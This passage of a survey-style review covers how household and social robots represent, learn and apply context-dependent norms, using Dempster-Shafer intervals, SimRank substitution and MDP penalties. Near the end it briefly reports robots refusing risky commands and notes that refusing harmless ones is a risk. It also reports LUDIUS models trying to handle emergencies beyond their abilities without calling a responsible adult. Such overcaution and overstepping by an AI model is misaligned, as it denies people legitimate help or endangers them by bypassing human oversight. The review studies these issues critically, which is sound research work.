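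The strongest cue was a "privacy issue", meaning that another adult was in the participant's space, with a coefficient of 0.644. Next came a missed session question (0.554), sadness (0.463) and discussion of barriers to the participant's goals (0.446). Fear had a negative coefficient, so, other things being equal, the model is less likely to recommend helping a frightened participant. According to the paper, fear alone may be too weak a signal to justify stepping in. But a weak signal should have a coefficient near zero, so the negative one may instead come from fear overlapping with other cues. Because the model makes only one decision, its ranking is comparable to a ranking for a single norm.

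In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) use Li and colleagues' ten norms but rank the norms rather than context factors. They gave ten vision-language models 8,707 computer-generated household scenes and had them choose among actions that favour different norms. The models often chose safety and accommodation, and seldom privacy or the security of sensitive information. By contrast, people in both countries of the 2019 survey preferred the robot to ask for payment details rather than look them up, which favours security over efficiency, though the scenes are too different for a direct comparison. Researchers could use this benchmark to rank context factors by testing how much the models' preference for safety over privacy changes with the room, the time of day or the number of people present.

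*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a language model instead of ratings for this step, and the model judges one factor at a time. In one test, a robot arm carries a fragile coffee cup over a table. For each feature, such as the tilt of the cup or the distance to a laptop, the model answers whether ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome. This is closer to moral weight than a tree's ranking, because it depends on consequences rather than on how often a feature varies in a sample. But the answer is only yes or no, so the features judged necessary aren't ranked against each other. The model is also instructed to answer no when it is unsure, which is risky for a factor such as danger.

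A better survey could use conjoint analysis, in which people choose between descriptions that combine several attributes. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) applied it to the design of care robots. The robot's size accounted for 41.0 per cent of the total importance, its way of moving for 28.5, the room for 15.3 and the style for 15.2. If researchers described situations instead of robots, they could vary the combinations of places, dangers, tasks and relationships, and each location would no longer be tied to a single scenario.

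The shares would still depend on which values of each factor a study included. In the care-robot study, the bedroom had a utility of +0.29, the living room −0.08 and the kitchen −0.20, so the room could change a robot's appeal by up to 0.49. Without the bedroom, the gap between the remaining rooms would have been 0.12, and room would probably have ranked last among the factors.

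## How can a robot represent doubt about the norms of a context?

A robot outside a closed bathroom door can be unsure about two things. It may hear water running and not know whether somebody is in there or just left the tap on, which is doubt about the context. Or it may know that somebody is in there but not whether this family minds a robot coming in, which is doubt about the norm. With better sensors, the robot can tell whether the room is occupied, but it has to ask or watch how people react to learn what the family minds. A context tree that stops early at an average rating doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of doubt, since a middling rating can come from people who disagree or from situations that the robot cannot tell apart.

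### A firefighter who is half sure of the danger

In *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, Criado, Argente and colleagues deal with doubt about the context by extending a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that chooses actions by comparing what it believes, what it wants and what it has already decided to do. Their agent is graded, meaning that every belief, desire and intention has a strength between 0 and 1.

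Their example is a simulated firefighter with one norm, an obligation to abort a rescue when the building becomes too risky. Three experts rate the importance of this norm at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to experts who disagree with the others, so it arrives at 0.64 instead of the plain average of 0.58. It is only half sure that the building is risky, but certain that it has the role of firefighter. The relevance of the norm is the product of these numbers:

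0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32

A norm of importance 0.32 that certainly applies would have the same relevance. Looking at the fire again could change the result only in the original case, where the robot is unsure whether the norm applies, so the robot should also store the separate numbers.

The rule for ending a norm has a worse problem. The agent reduces the norm's relevance by its certainty that the fire is out, to a minimum of zero. If it is 40 per cent sure that the fire is out, the relevance falls from 0.32 to 0, so the agent drops its duty to leave a building that it thinks is probably still burning. Multiplying 0.32 by the remaining 60 per cent would keep the norm active, with a relevance of 0.19.

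The agent decides whether to comply by comparing the likely consequences. In the example, the firefighter has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if it leaves and a 25 per cent chance of saving another victim if it stays, and it values both lives equally. Criado and colleagues calculate a willingness to comply of 0.13, which is above their threshold of 0.05, so the firefighter leaves. The doubt about the danger affects only the strength of its desire to leave (0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04), not the comparison with the threshold.

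The graded agent was tested on grids with randomly placed victims and a spreading fire, and scored on the victims it rescued and its own survival. It scored 66.8 per cent. A firefighter that left whenever the risk passed a fixed threshold scored 63.1 per cent, and one that ignored the norm scored 22.5 per cent. A "brave" version of the graded agent, which valued the victims' lives more than its own, scored 36.4 per cent.

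We can learn little about doubt from this experiment, because every firefighter could see exactly which neighbouring squares were on fire. The "risk" was the share of neighbouring squares that were burning, so it measured danger rather than the agent's uncertainty. The graded agent also considered the distance to the exit and the victims, which the fixed-threshold agent ignored. That difference alone could explain a lead of less than four points.

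### Mass, belief and plausibility

A single probability also cannot show whether a robot is unsure because it lacks evidence or because people disagree. If a robot has never heard anyone mention talking in the library, it might put the probability that people may talk there at 0.5. If it has asked a hundred people and half said yes, it would also put it at 0.5. One more answer should change its estimate a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

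Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s, represents this difference with a pair of numbers. It starts from a set of possible answers, called the frame of discernment, of which exactly one is true. The robot distributes a total mass of 1 over these answers and groups of them. Mass on a group is evidence that the true answer is in the group, without favouring any member.

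Suppose the question is whether people may talk in the library. The robot puts a mass of 0.5 on "yes", 0.2 on "no", and 0.3 on the group "yes or no", which represents what it doesn't know. It can then calculate two quantities for any answer:

- The belief is the mass that definitely supports the answer. For "yes" it is 0.5.
- The plausibility is the mass that doesn't contradict the answer. For "yes" it is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

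Together they form the uncertainty interval [0.5, 0.8]. A robot with no evidence has the interval [0, 1], and one that is certain has [1, 1] or [0, 0].

Groups of answers are more useful when there are more than two answers. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) gives the example of a child who sees someone throw peanut shells on the floor of a restaurant. Nobody objects, so the behaviour is presumably not forbidden, but the child can't tell whether it is obligatory or optional. If the child puts a mass of 0.8 on "obligatory or optional" and the remaining 0.2 on the group of all three answers, the interval for "forbidden" is [0, 0.2]. The interval for "obligatory" is still [0, 1], because the child has seen nothing that distinguishes it from "optional".

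The theory can also represent doubt about the situation. In an example from *Towards a computational model of social norms* (2018), a seller on the Spanish Steps in Rome offers a passer-by a flower as a gift. After the offer, the model assigns a mass of only 0.3 to the flower being a gift and leaves 0.7 undecided. If the seller then asks for money, it becomes certain that the flower is not a gift.

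### Norms with intervals

Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, attach an uncertainty interval to each norm and call the result a belief-theoretic norm. It has the form

[α, β] :: C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ D(A)

where the Cs are context conditions, D is the deontic modality and A is an action or state. The robot's belief that the norm holds in that context is α, and the plausibility is β. Their examples all concern a library:

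| Norm in the library | Interval |
|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] |
| Reading is permitted | [0.8, 0.95] |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] |

The centre of an interval indicates how likely the norm is to hold, and the width indicates how much evidence is missing. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, talking is almost certainly not obligatory, but whether it is forbidden remains open. They describe the interval for "talking is obligatory" as tight and the one for "talking is forbidden" as wider, but both are 0.3 wide. The intervals differ only in their centres, which are 0.15 for "obligatory" and 0.45 for "forbidden".

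A norm frame is a set of norms with the same context conditions and the same modality. The bans on yelling and talking in the library form one frame, and the two obligations form another. A robot that has just entered a library can ignore every frame for other places. The term's meaning varies between papers, and Olson and Forbus use it for the record of a single norm.

This scheme gives each modality its own frame, so a robot can be confident that talking is both permitted and forbidden. Olson and Forbus avoid this by treating "obligatory", "optional" and "forbidden" as competing answers to one question, so evidence for one counts against the others.

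### What 460 people thought was allowed

Two experiments supplied the data for learning the intervals. The first used the same kind of picture task that Malle, Rosen and their co-authors describe, but with 100 people, some of whom listed what is permitted in the eight scenes. Of those who listed permitted actions for the library, 84 per cent typed "reading", 68 per cent "studying" and 32 per cent "using computers". People usually typed the most popular answers early. The top seven permitted actions for each scene made a list of 56, and only five of these actions appeared in more than one scene.

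In the second experiment, 360 people saw the same pictures and judged 14 actions for each. Seven were native actions, which people had typed most often for that scene, and seven were imports, which people had typed for other scenes. For the library, the imports included eating (from the beach), running (from the jogging path) and washing hands (from a public bathroom). The table shows how often people accepted an action as permitted.

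| Scene | Native actions | Imported actions |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 99% | 43% |
| Jogging path | 99% | 75% |
| All eight scenes | 97.2% | 66.1% |

The gap shows how much permission depends on the context. A robot that assumed actions allowed in one place are allowed in the others would have contradicted about a third of the judgements on imported actions. But people accepted the other two thirds, although few of these had come to anyone's mind for that scene. A robot therefore shouldn't treat an action as forbidden just because nobody lists it as permitted.

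### Learning the intervals

The learning algorithm processes one person's answers at a time:

1. Give every norm in the frame the interval [0, 1].
2. Take one person's answers, a string of yeses and noes with one entry for each norm in the frame.
3. For each norm, calculate its conditional belief and plausibility, which are the values it would have if this person's answers were true.
4. Multiply the norm's old belief by a weight p₁ and the conditional belief by a weight p₂, and add the results to get the new belief. Do the same for plausibility. The two weights add up to 1.
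5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next person, and report the intervals after the last one.

The conditional belief in a norm N given the answers d is

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

Here N ∩ d is the case where the answers are true and the norm holds, and d \ N is the case where the answers are true and the norm doesn't hold. If the person said the norm holds, the second case is impossible and the formula gives 1. If the person said it doesn't, the first case is impossible and the formula gives 0. The conditional plausibility has the same values.

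Suppose the weights are 0.9 for old knowledge and 0.1 for each new answer, and the interval from belief to plausibility starts at [0, 1]. One person says that talking is permitted, which raises the belief to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves the plausibility at 1. A second person says that it isn't, which lowers the belief to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the plausibility to 0.9.

Each answer narrows the interval by a tenth, whatever the answer is. The interval is 0.35 wide after ten answers and 0.04 after thirty. Its width therefore reflects the amount of evidence, and its centre how far people agree.

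The centre of the interval depends on the order of the answers as well as the level of agreement, because later answers count for more. If five people say yes and then five say no, the result is [0.24, 0.59], but if the noes come first, it is [0.41, 0.76]. Giving later answers more weight is useful when customs change, but not when the order is arbitrary. Sarathy and colleagues ran the algorithm through the data several times in random order, which reduces the problem. A designer could instead give the first answer a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on, which makes all answers count equally.

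The number of hypotheses is another difficulty. The frame of discernment contains every possible string of answers, so k norms produce 2ᵏ hypotheses. The 14 actions in the experiment give 16,384, and 30 actions would give more than a billion. If the conditional values are always 1 or 0, as in this example, the robot can store two numbers per norm instead, but it would then lose information about which norms go together, such as that people who forbid talking usually forbid yelling too.

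In the first test, the algorithm learned from 30 people's judgements of six actions in the library and six on the jogging path. Four actions, including running, appeared in both sets, and the learned intervals differed between the two places, as people's answers did.

### Learning at the boardroom door

A real robot has to work out which place each observation belongs to. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, simulates two agents that walk through a library into a boardroom and learn what is permitted in each. One agent always knows which room it is in. The other is unsure near the door, so it counts what it observes there as evidence about both rooms, to different degrees. The table shows some of the results.

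| Permitted action | People who agreed | Agent sure of the room | Agent unsure at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | No data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

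The second agent, which was uncertain about its context, ended up more confident about the norms than the first and was wrong about several of them. Its intervals are narrower because it used the observations at the door twice. It also mixed in evidence from the boardroom, which led it to conclude that talking in the library was probably permitted, although most people thought it was not. For the ten norms with data, all the first agent's intervals contain the share of people who agreed, while six of the second agent's miss it, some only narrowly. The second agent also produced an estimate for drinking in the library, for which it had no evidence.

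Sarathy and colleagues predicted the narrowing and suggested that an agent with poor context detection could discover the problem by comparing its intervals with those of other agents. A simpler precaution would be for the robot to set aside its observations from the doorway until it knows which room it was looking into.

In the same results, the width of an interval does not show how much people agree, although the paper says the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement among them. The first agent's ten intervals are all between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, while agreement ranged from 32 to 100 per cent. If the robot has asked the same number of people, a split community and a unanimous one get about equally wide intervals.

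Missing evidence also pulls the interval's centre towards 0.5. Everyone agreed that reading is permitted in the library, but the first agent's interval for it is [0.63, 1.0], with a centre of about 0.82. To estimate agreement alone, the robot can divide the lower bound by one minus the width. For talking in the library, this gives 0.27 / 0.63 = 0.43, close to the actual 42 per cent.

### A robot that asks

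In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) tested the representation on a physical robot, the humanoid Pepper. They drove it to ten locations on a university campus: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. At each location, Pepper filmed the room and either named the type of scene or announced that it was new. It was right at four of the five locations where the type was new and at four of the five where it was familiar. The experimenter then typed in the correct label, so recognition errors did not affect the norms.

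Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was permitted to do things such as walk, watch or talk quietly. It picked the actions at random from a set of six. The limit of three was meant to avoid annoying people, and the questions took about ten seconds.

Ayub and Wagner used the 2017 notation, but their intervals mean something different. After one answer, Pepper set the interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0], which is complete certainty based on one person. A contradictory second answer widened the interval. When the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted in one library but was permitted in the next, the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. The original algorithm starts from ignorance and narrows the interval with each answer, which is safer for a robot that has asked only once.

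The answers are hard to interpret. Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, three at each of ten locations, and it learned intervals for 24 combinations of scene and action. At most six questions were therefore repeats. Six of the intervals reflect contradictory answers, so every repeated question must have received the opposite answer. Even being quiet in a library got one yes and one no. The experimenter typed all the answers, so they don't show how often real library users would disagree. Pepper also never acted on what it had learned, which Ayub and Wagner left to future work.

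A robot could be more efficient by asking about the action it is about to perform, or the one with the widest interval, rather than choosing its questions at random. It could also stop asking about actions on which it already has plenty of evidence.

### More than one label

The 2017 definition allows several context conditions, but the tests used a single label such as "library", which is too coarse for norms that also depend on people's roles.

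In *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020) used richer contexts to learn norms of politeness. People often make requests indirectly. A customer who tells a waiter "I could use some water" wants the waiter to bring some, but someone who says it to a friend at the gym may only mean that they are thirsty. Each norm therefore links a sentence and a context to an intention.

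In the first stage, 163 people wrote down what a speaker might mean by sentences such as "Could I have some noodles?" In the second, 37 people on a college campus imagined being in a restaurant or at a friend's house, either as a waiter or not, and judged six possible meanings for each of five sentences. The researchers then ran the 2017 algorithm with no context, with only the place, with only the listener's role, and with both.

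Each condition added to a norm left fewer judgements as evidence for it. There were 74 judgements for a norm without context, about 37 for a norm with a place or a role, and about 18 for a norm with both. At this rate, norms that specified all 11 factors of the context tree would have almost no data. Wen and colleagues note that the width of an interval depends directly on how many conditions the norm has.

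They keep only norms whose interval has its centre above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 they keep 115 norms, and with 0.81 only six. Three of those six are about the same sentence, "Will you get me some noodles?", understood as a request to fetch noodles:

| Context | Interval | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Any | [0.88, 0.96] | 0.92 |
| The listener is not a waiter | [0.73, 0.97] | 0.85 |
| The conversation is not in a restaurant | [0.70, 0.97] | 0.84 |

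Dividing each lower bound by one minus the width gives 0.96 in all three cases, so people agreed equally in each context. The general norm seems to be the most reliable because its centre is higher, but the centres differ only because the specific norms had less data. Selecting norms by their centres therefore favours general ones, even when an exception is real but rare. A robot could avoid this by applying one threshold to the estimated agreement and another to the width.

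### Witnesses and votes

Robots can also learn norms from what people tell them. Olson and Forbus built a system that takes sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom" and turns each into evidence. It puts a mass of 0.9 on the claim and 0.1 on the full set of possible answers, because it never treats a speaker as fully reliable. The system also separates how common a behaviour is from whether people approve of it, as Malle, Bello and Scheutz do.

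It uses Dempster's rule of combination instead of a weighted average. The rule multiplies the masses from two sources and assigns each product to whatever the two claims have in common. It discards the products of contradictory claims and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

In Olson and Forbus's example, a bus driver and a sign both say that passengers may eat on the bus, two friends say that they should not, and a stranger says that they should. "Optional" and "forbidden" tie, each with the interval [0.47, 0.48]. The narrow intervals mean that the system has almost no ignorance left, even though the five statements conflict.

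If the stranger had agreed with the friends, the vote would have been three to two against eating. Dempster's rule would then give "forbidden" a belief of 0.91, which is enough for the system to accept the ban. The rule treats speakers as independent witnesses to a single fact, so three fairly reliable witnesses against two are strong evidence. That suits a question such as whether the bus company has a rule about food. An average is better if the question is what passengers approve of, because each speaker is then more like a voter, and three out of five is only 60 per cent.

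The system answered all 94 test questions correctly after training on 100 sentences. The questions checked whether it believed what those sentences said, so the result shows that it reads and stores simple statements properly, but not that its beliefs match those of a community.

Neither method suits a norm that one person is entitled to change, because that person's latest statement should replace the earlier ones. The SocialBot program in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* lets users of Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program, tell it which of their personal details it must or must not share. If a user who had always allowed sharing withdrew her permission, she would have to state the ban seven times before an average with a weight of 0.1 brought the plausibility of the permission below one half.

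*NormGym* (2026) suggests that learners without explicit intervals can stop revising their beliefs too soon. It tests how language-model agents learn norms by interacting with others. The agents' stated beliefs improved most after they broke a norm themselves, less after they saw others break one, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. These beliefs also stopped improving early, although the agents kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching and their own experience. The 2017 algorithm can learn from compliance, because it counts a student who reads in the library as evidence that reading is permitted. With a fixed weight for new evidence, it also keeps learning, so a sanction would still shift the interval after a thousand earlier observations.

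## What can a robot do in a context it has never met?

Krishnamoorthy gives the example of a robot that knows which norms apply when its owner cooks in the kitchen, but has never seen a guest cook there. When a guest does, the robot searches its context tree, gets past the tests for the kitchen and for cooking, and then finds no branch for a guest. Gaps like this are unavoidable because the survey behind the context tree covered only 15 scenarios.

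### Borrowing norms from a similar value

Krishnamoorthy proposes replacing the unknown value with the most similar known value of the same factor. In his example, the robot replaces the guest with the owner, continues the search, and follows the norms for the owner cooking.

The robot needs a graph to find the most similar value. Each value of each context factor is a node, and a link joins two nodes if they appear in the same scenario. Two values of the same factor never share a link, because a scenario has only one person, one place and one task.

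The robot then compares nodes with SimRank, an algorithm that Jeh and Widom, in *SimRank* (2002), developed for finding related web pages, research papers and products. Its basic idea is that two things are similar if they are linked to similar things. The similarity of a node to itself is 1. For two different nodes a and b, it is

s(a, b) = C / (|N(a)| × |N(b)|) × Σ s(x, y)

Here N(a) is the set of nodes linked to a, and |N(a)| is the size of that set. The sum covers every pair of a node x from N(a) and a node y from N(b). The score is the average similarity between a's neighbours and b's neighbours, multiplied by a constant C between 0 and 1. Since each score depends on other scores, the program starts with 1 for pairs of identical nodes and 0 for all other pairs, then recalculates in rounds. In Jeh and Widom's experiments, the rankings settled within about five rounds.

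Suppose the robot's scenarios, leaving out the tasks, link the owner to the kitchen and the bedroom, the guest to the kitchen and the hallway, and a stranger to the hallway. With C = 0.8, the first round goes as follows:

- Guest and owner: two places each make four pairs, and one pair is identical (kitchen and kitchen). The score is 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2.
- Guest and stranger: two places and one place make two pairs, and one pair is identical (hallway and hallway). The score is 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4.

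Further rounds raise the scores to 0.48 and 0.59 without changing their order. The robot therefore applies the norms for a stranger to the guest, and might watch the guest closely and report to the owner.

Jeh and Widom also explain the score with two walkers who start at the two nodes and follow random links in step with each other. The sooner they are likely to meet, the higher the score. A walker who starts at the stranger can only go to the hallway, and one who starts at the guest goes there half the time, so they meet on the first step half the time. The owner and the guest each have two places to go, so their walkers meet in the kitchen only a quarter of the time. The stranger therefore gets a higher score with the guest than the owner does, because the robot has only one link for him.

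Jeh and Widom suggest correcting for little-known items by multiplying the score by the candidate's number of links raised to a power. A power of 0.5 worked best for the research papers they tested. With this correction, the scores would be 0.48 × √2 = 0.68 for the owner and 0.59 for the stranger, so the owner would win. Krishnamoorthy uses the formula without the correction.

Adding one scenario can also reverse the result. If the list includes a guest in the bedroom, the guest has three places and shares two of them with the owner. Both scores are then 0.27 in the first round, but the owner leads by 0.43 to 0.37 in the second and stays ahead in later rounds. A real graph would also include tasks, dangers and relationships, so each person would have more links and a single scenario would usually matter less. But whether the guest gets the owner's norms or the stranger's could still depend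 on which scenarios somebody happened to write down.

Borrowing from the stranger also fails at first, because the stranger has never been in the kitchen either. The robot has no norms for a stranger cooking there, so it would need another substitution. Krishnamoorthy describes the choice in one place as a search for the most similar value in the graph and in another as a choice among the branches of the tree. If the robot considers only branches that exist at this point in the tree, and only the owner has ever cooked in the kitchen, it will choose the owner whatever his SimRank score.

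The method also cannot handle a value that is completely new. A plumber who appears in no scenario has no links, so SimRank gives the plumber a similarity of 0 to everyone else. The robot can compare the guest with the owner only because it has met guests elsewhere.

### Do similar values share norms?

The substitution assumes that values which occur alongside similar values also have similar norms. For a guest and an owner, this is only partly true. A guest may use the kitchen, the living room and the hallway as the owner does, and still have no right to command the robot or enter private rooms. If the robot normally reads the owner's messages aloud while he cooks, after the substitution it would read them to the guest.

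The assumption is more dangerous for a child, who probably shares more rooms with the owner than any guest does. A robot that has never seen the child cook might apply the owner's norms to the child and leave them alone at a lit stove.

A link in the graph records only that two values occurred together, not whether they should have. The scenario with the guest in the bedroom may be in the list because the guest was snooping. It would still make the guest look more like the owner, so the robot would be more likely to give the guest the owner's privileges because the guest had violated the owner's privacy.

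SimRank also gives each pair of values only one score, regardless of the norm. In the outfit scenario from Li and colleagues' survey, replacing a friend with a stranger would be a mistake in China but would make little difference in the United States. Jeh and Widom say that SimRank measures only the structure of the links and should be combined with other measures of similarity. For example, a household robot could compare the ratings that two people received in situations where it knows both ratings.

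Krishnamoorthy did not measure how often the substitutions lead to the right norms, though he writes that more varied scenarios should improve the method. Jeh and Widom did test SimRank on research papers. It did about 45 per cent better at finding papers with shared citations, and 36 per cent better at finding papers with similar titles, than counting how often other papers cite two papers together. Shared citations and similar titles are reasonable signs that two papers are about the same subject, but they don't show whether a robot would pick the right norms. A direct test would be to hide the ratings for, say, all guests in the kitchen, let the robot borrow ratings from somebody else, and compare the borrowed ratings with the hidden ones.

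### Norms follow reasons

Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, give a deeper reason to doubt that similarity is enough. They argue that norms and contexts shape each other through people's reasons for acting. For example, people avoid swearing around children because they don't want children to hear it. This norm usually doesn't apply in a rowdy bar, but if the bartender has to bring a child to work briefly, the customers should watch their language.

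A robot that relied on substitution would probably misjudge whether swearing is acceptable around a child in a bar. Its bar scenarios all involve only adults, so it would replace the child with an adult and conclude that swearing is fine. This substitution removes the child's presence, the one fact that matters. Someone who knows the reason for the norm doesn't need an earlier example of a child in a bar.

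A norm can also stop applying in a familiar place when the reason for it is absent. Two adults telling crude jokes should stop when they walk into an elementary school, but perhaps not if they are there to repair the building in the summer, when the children are away.

Reasons can change which places count as alike. When medics carry a patient out of a library through an office and a bookshop, people in all three should make way and leave the medics alone. For those few minutes, the emergency matters more than the differences between the places. The same expectation doesn't extend to a utility room where an electrician is making a critical repair, because that work is also urgent. A fixed similarity score for a library and a bookshop cannot represent this change.

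If a robot stored the reason for each norm, it could check whether each of the owner's norms still applies when the guest starts cooking. The duty to watch an unattended pan carries over because the risk of fire is the same whoever is cooking. The robot obeys the cook because the cook owns it, so that duty mostly does not carry over. Krishnamoorthy's method borrows the whole set of norms at once, but whether a norm carries over depends on the norm itself as well as on how similar the two people are.

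Arnold and Scheutz support their argument with imagined cases, and they haven't built a robot that reasons this way. They recommend combining logical inference with learning from data, but leave open how to represent a reason so that a program can use it. People can also abuse reasons. A guest who wants to see the owner's bedroom can claim that the owner wouldn't mind, and Arnold and Scheutz accept that a robot would need limits on which justifications it considers.

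### Stopping, asking, caution and refusal

The robot has other options besides borrowing.

| Response | What happens when the guest cooks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the last known node | The robot follows the average norms for cooking in the kitchen | The average ignores that the cook is a guest |
| Ask a person | The robot asks the owner what guests may do | The question interrupts people, and the answer may come too late |
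| Take the most cautious option | The robot applies the strictest norms it has for anybody | The robot may treat a friend as an intruder |
| Decline to act | The robot does nothing and explains why | The robot breaks any norm that requires it to act |

Krishnamoorthy warns that stopping early can activate the wrong norms, especially in novel situations, and presents substitution as the better approach. But in his example, the two approaches may lead to the same norms. If only the owner has ever cooked in the kitchen, the average at that node comes entirely from scenarios with the owner, so the robot follows the same norms whether it stops there or substitutes the owner.

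Asking works only if the person knows the answer and has the authority to give it. A guest may be the only person in the kitchen to ask, but the guest has an interest in being allowed to give orders. Even an impartial person may not speak for the household. In *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), people read scenes in which somebody gives a robot an instruction, such as to hand over a spatula, and several objects are in view. A norm, such as cooking with clean tools, favoured one of the objects. Across six norms, 37 to 65 per cent of votes fully matched the favoured object, and agreement among voters was at best slightly above chance. Two of the norms had only 17 votes each, and people may have shared a norm but disagreed about which object it favoured. Still, a robot that asks one person should treat the answer as evidence rather than a settled norm.

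When norms conflict, the cautious choice depends on which harm the robot is trying to avoid. A robot that stays out of the kitchen protects the guest's privacy but may miss a fire hazard. A designer who wants a cautious robot therefore has to rank the possible harms first.

Declining to act is not always safe either. In one test scene from *LUDIUS*, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for some. To pass, the robot must refuse and also move the cup away, because refusing alone leaves it within the child's reach.

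### Do robots ask when they should?

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) addresses part of this question by simulating a robot that receives commands and is unsure how risky they are. The robot can comply, refuse in several styles, ask for clarification or propose a safer alternative. The study scores its refusals with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if the robot refuses most of the commands it should refuse and few others. When the robot could no longer ask for clarification or propose alternatives, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.46, and the share of risky commands that it obeyed with harmful results rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent.

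This result is weaker support for asking than it seems. Kuzmenko and Shvai removed both options together, so it doesn't show how much asking contributed. They also programmed each clarification to halve the noise in the robot's estimate of the risk, which guarantees that asking is informative, but real people can misunderstand a question or give a misleading answer.

The simulation also includes users unlike those in training, combined with disturbances such as noisier risk estimates. In these unfamiliar conditions, the basic version of the robot's harmful compliance rose to 9.9 per cent, even though it refused about twice as often (27.9 times per episode instead of 14.2). Simulated trust fell from 0.94 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

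Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to rate a robot's responses to ten risky requests, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern for people's safety, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative. The study didn't test a robot that responded with a question. Every request was clearly dangerous, so the ratings don't show how people react when a robot refuses something harmless, which is the main risk of a policy of refusing.

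*LUDIUS* tests vision-language models that control a simulated household robot. Episodes with ambiguous instructions, in which the robot must decide whether to act, wait or ask, were among the easiest for the best models from six developers, with a pass rate of about 88 per cent. Relationship modelling, which includes judging what the robot may tell to whom, was among the three weakest skills, which had pass rates between 63 and 68 per cent. The guest in the kitchen is mainly a problem of relationship modelling. His request for the owner's messages is clear, so a robot that asks only about unclear instructions would have no reason to check with the owner.

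The models were also poor at recognising when they needed help. In the safety episodes, they most often failed by trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without calling a responsible adult in the home. But they followed norms well once they had them. When the house rules were reversed, models passed 56 of the 57 cases they had passed under the original rules. This suggests that asking is worthwhile, because the robot would probably follow even an unusual answer. However, the residents were simulated, and the designers wrote each episode to have one appropriate outcome, which a real household often doesn't offer.

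*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot that chooses among these three responses. A language model scores how well each possible behaviour fits the instruction, and if several fit, the robot asks a question that lists the options. This method again detects uncertainty about what a person wants, not about whether the robot should do it.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang et al., 2026) comes closer to addressing doubt about norms. In one example, a robot about to enter a room finds a "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door and tells the user about it instead of going in. The paper treats the sign as a mismatch between the world and what the user assumed when giving the command, as when someone asks the robot to turn off a light that is already off. Reporting the mismatch has little downside and leaves the decision to a person. But the example is qualitative, and the norm is explicit on the sign,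 whereas the robot has nothing in the kitchen from which to learn which of the owner's privileges a guest has.

Krishnamoorthy also planned to let people correct the norms that the robot infers, and to use their feedback to add links to both the tree and the graph. Only the tree could store the correction itself. If the owner says that guests must never use the stove, the new scenario links "guest" to "cooking" in the graph, and SimRank will then rate guests as more similar to the owner.

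## How do the active norms change the robot's plan?

Once a robot knows which norms are active, it still has to choose an action, and the norms often get in the way of its task. To weigh the two, many robots plan with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with these parts:

- states, which are the situations the robot can be in
- actions
- transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action leads from one state to another and depend only on the current state and action
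- rewards, which are points for each transition
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

A policy assigns an action to each state. The best policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Suppose a robot car is on the last stretch of road before its destination. If it drives fast, it arrives in one time step. If it drives slowly, it has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in that step and otherwise stays on the same stretch. Arriving earns 100 points, and γ is 0.9. The value of a state s is

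V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where a is an action and s′ a possible next state. Driving fast is worth 100 points. Always driving slowly is worth V = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, which gives 90.9 points, so the car drives fast.

A norm enters the model as a penalty B, a negative number that the planner adds to the task reward R₀:

R(s, a, s′) = R₀(s, a, s′) + B(s, a, s′)

If the penalty for breaking the speed limit is 20 points, driving fast scores only 80, and the car slows down. If the penalty is 5 points, driving fast scores 95, and the car breaks the limit. The car stays within the limit only if the penalty is more than about 9.1 points.

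### One plan for each set of norms

Norms also become active and inactive during a journey. The planner can represent this by having each state specify where the car is and which norms are active. But each norm then doubles the number of states, so 100 positions and 20 norms produce about 105 million states.

Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, proposed a modular method. Before the robot starts work, a program computes one policy without norms and one for each set of norms that can be active together. The models used to compute these policies have the same states, actions and transition probabilities, and differ only in their penalties. While working, the robot looks up the policy for the currently active norms, takes one action, then checks again which norms are active.

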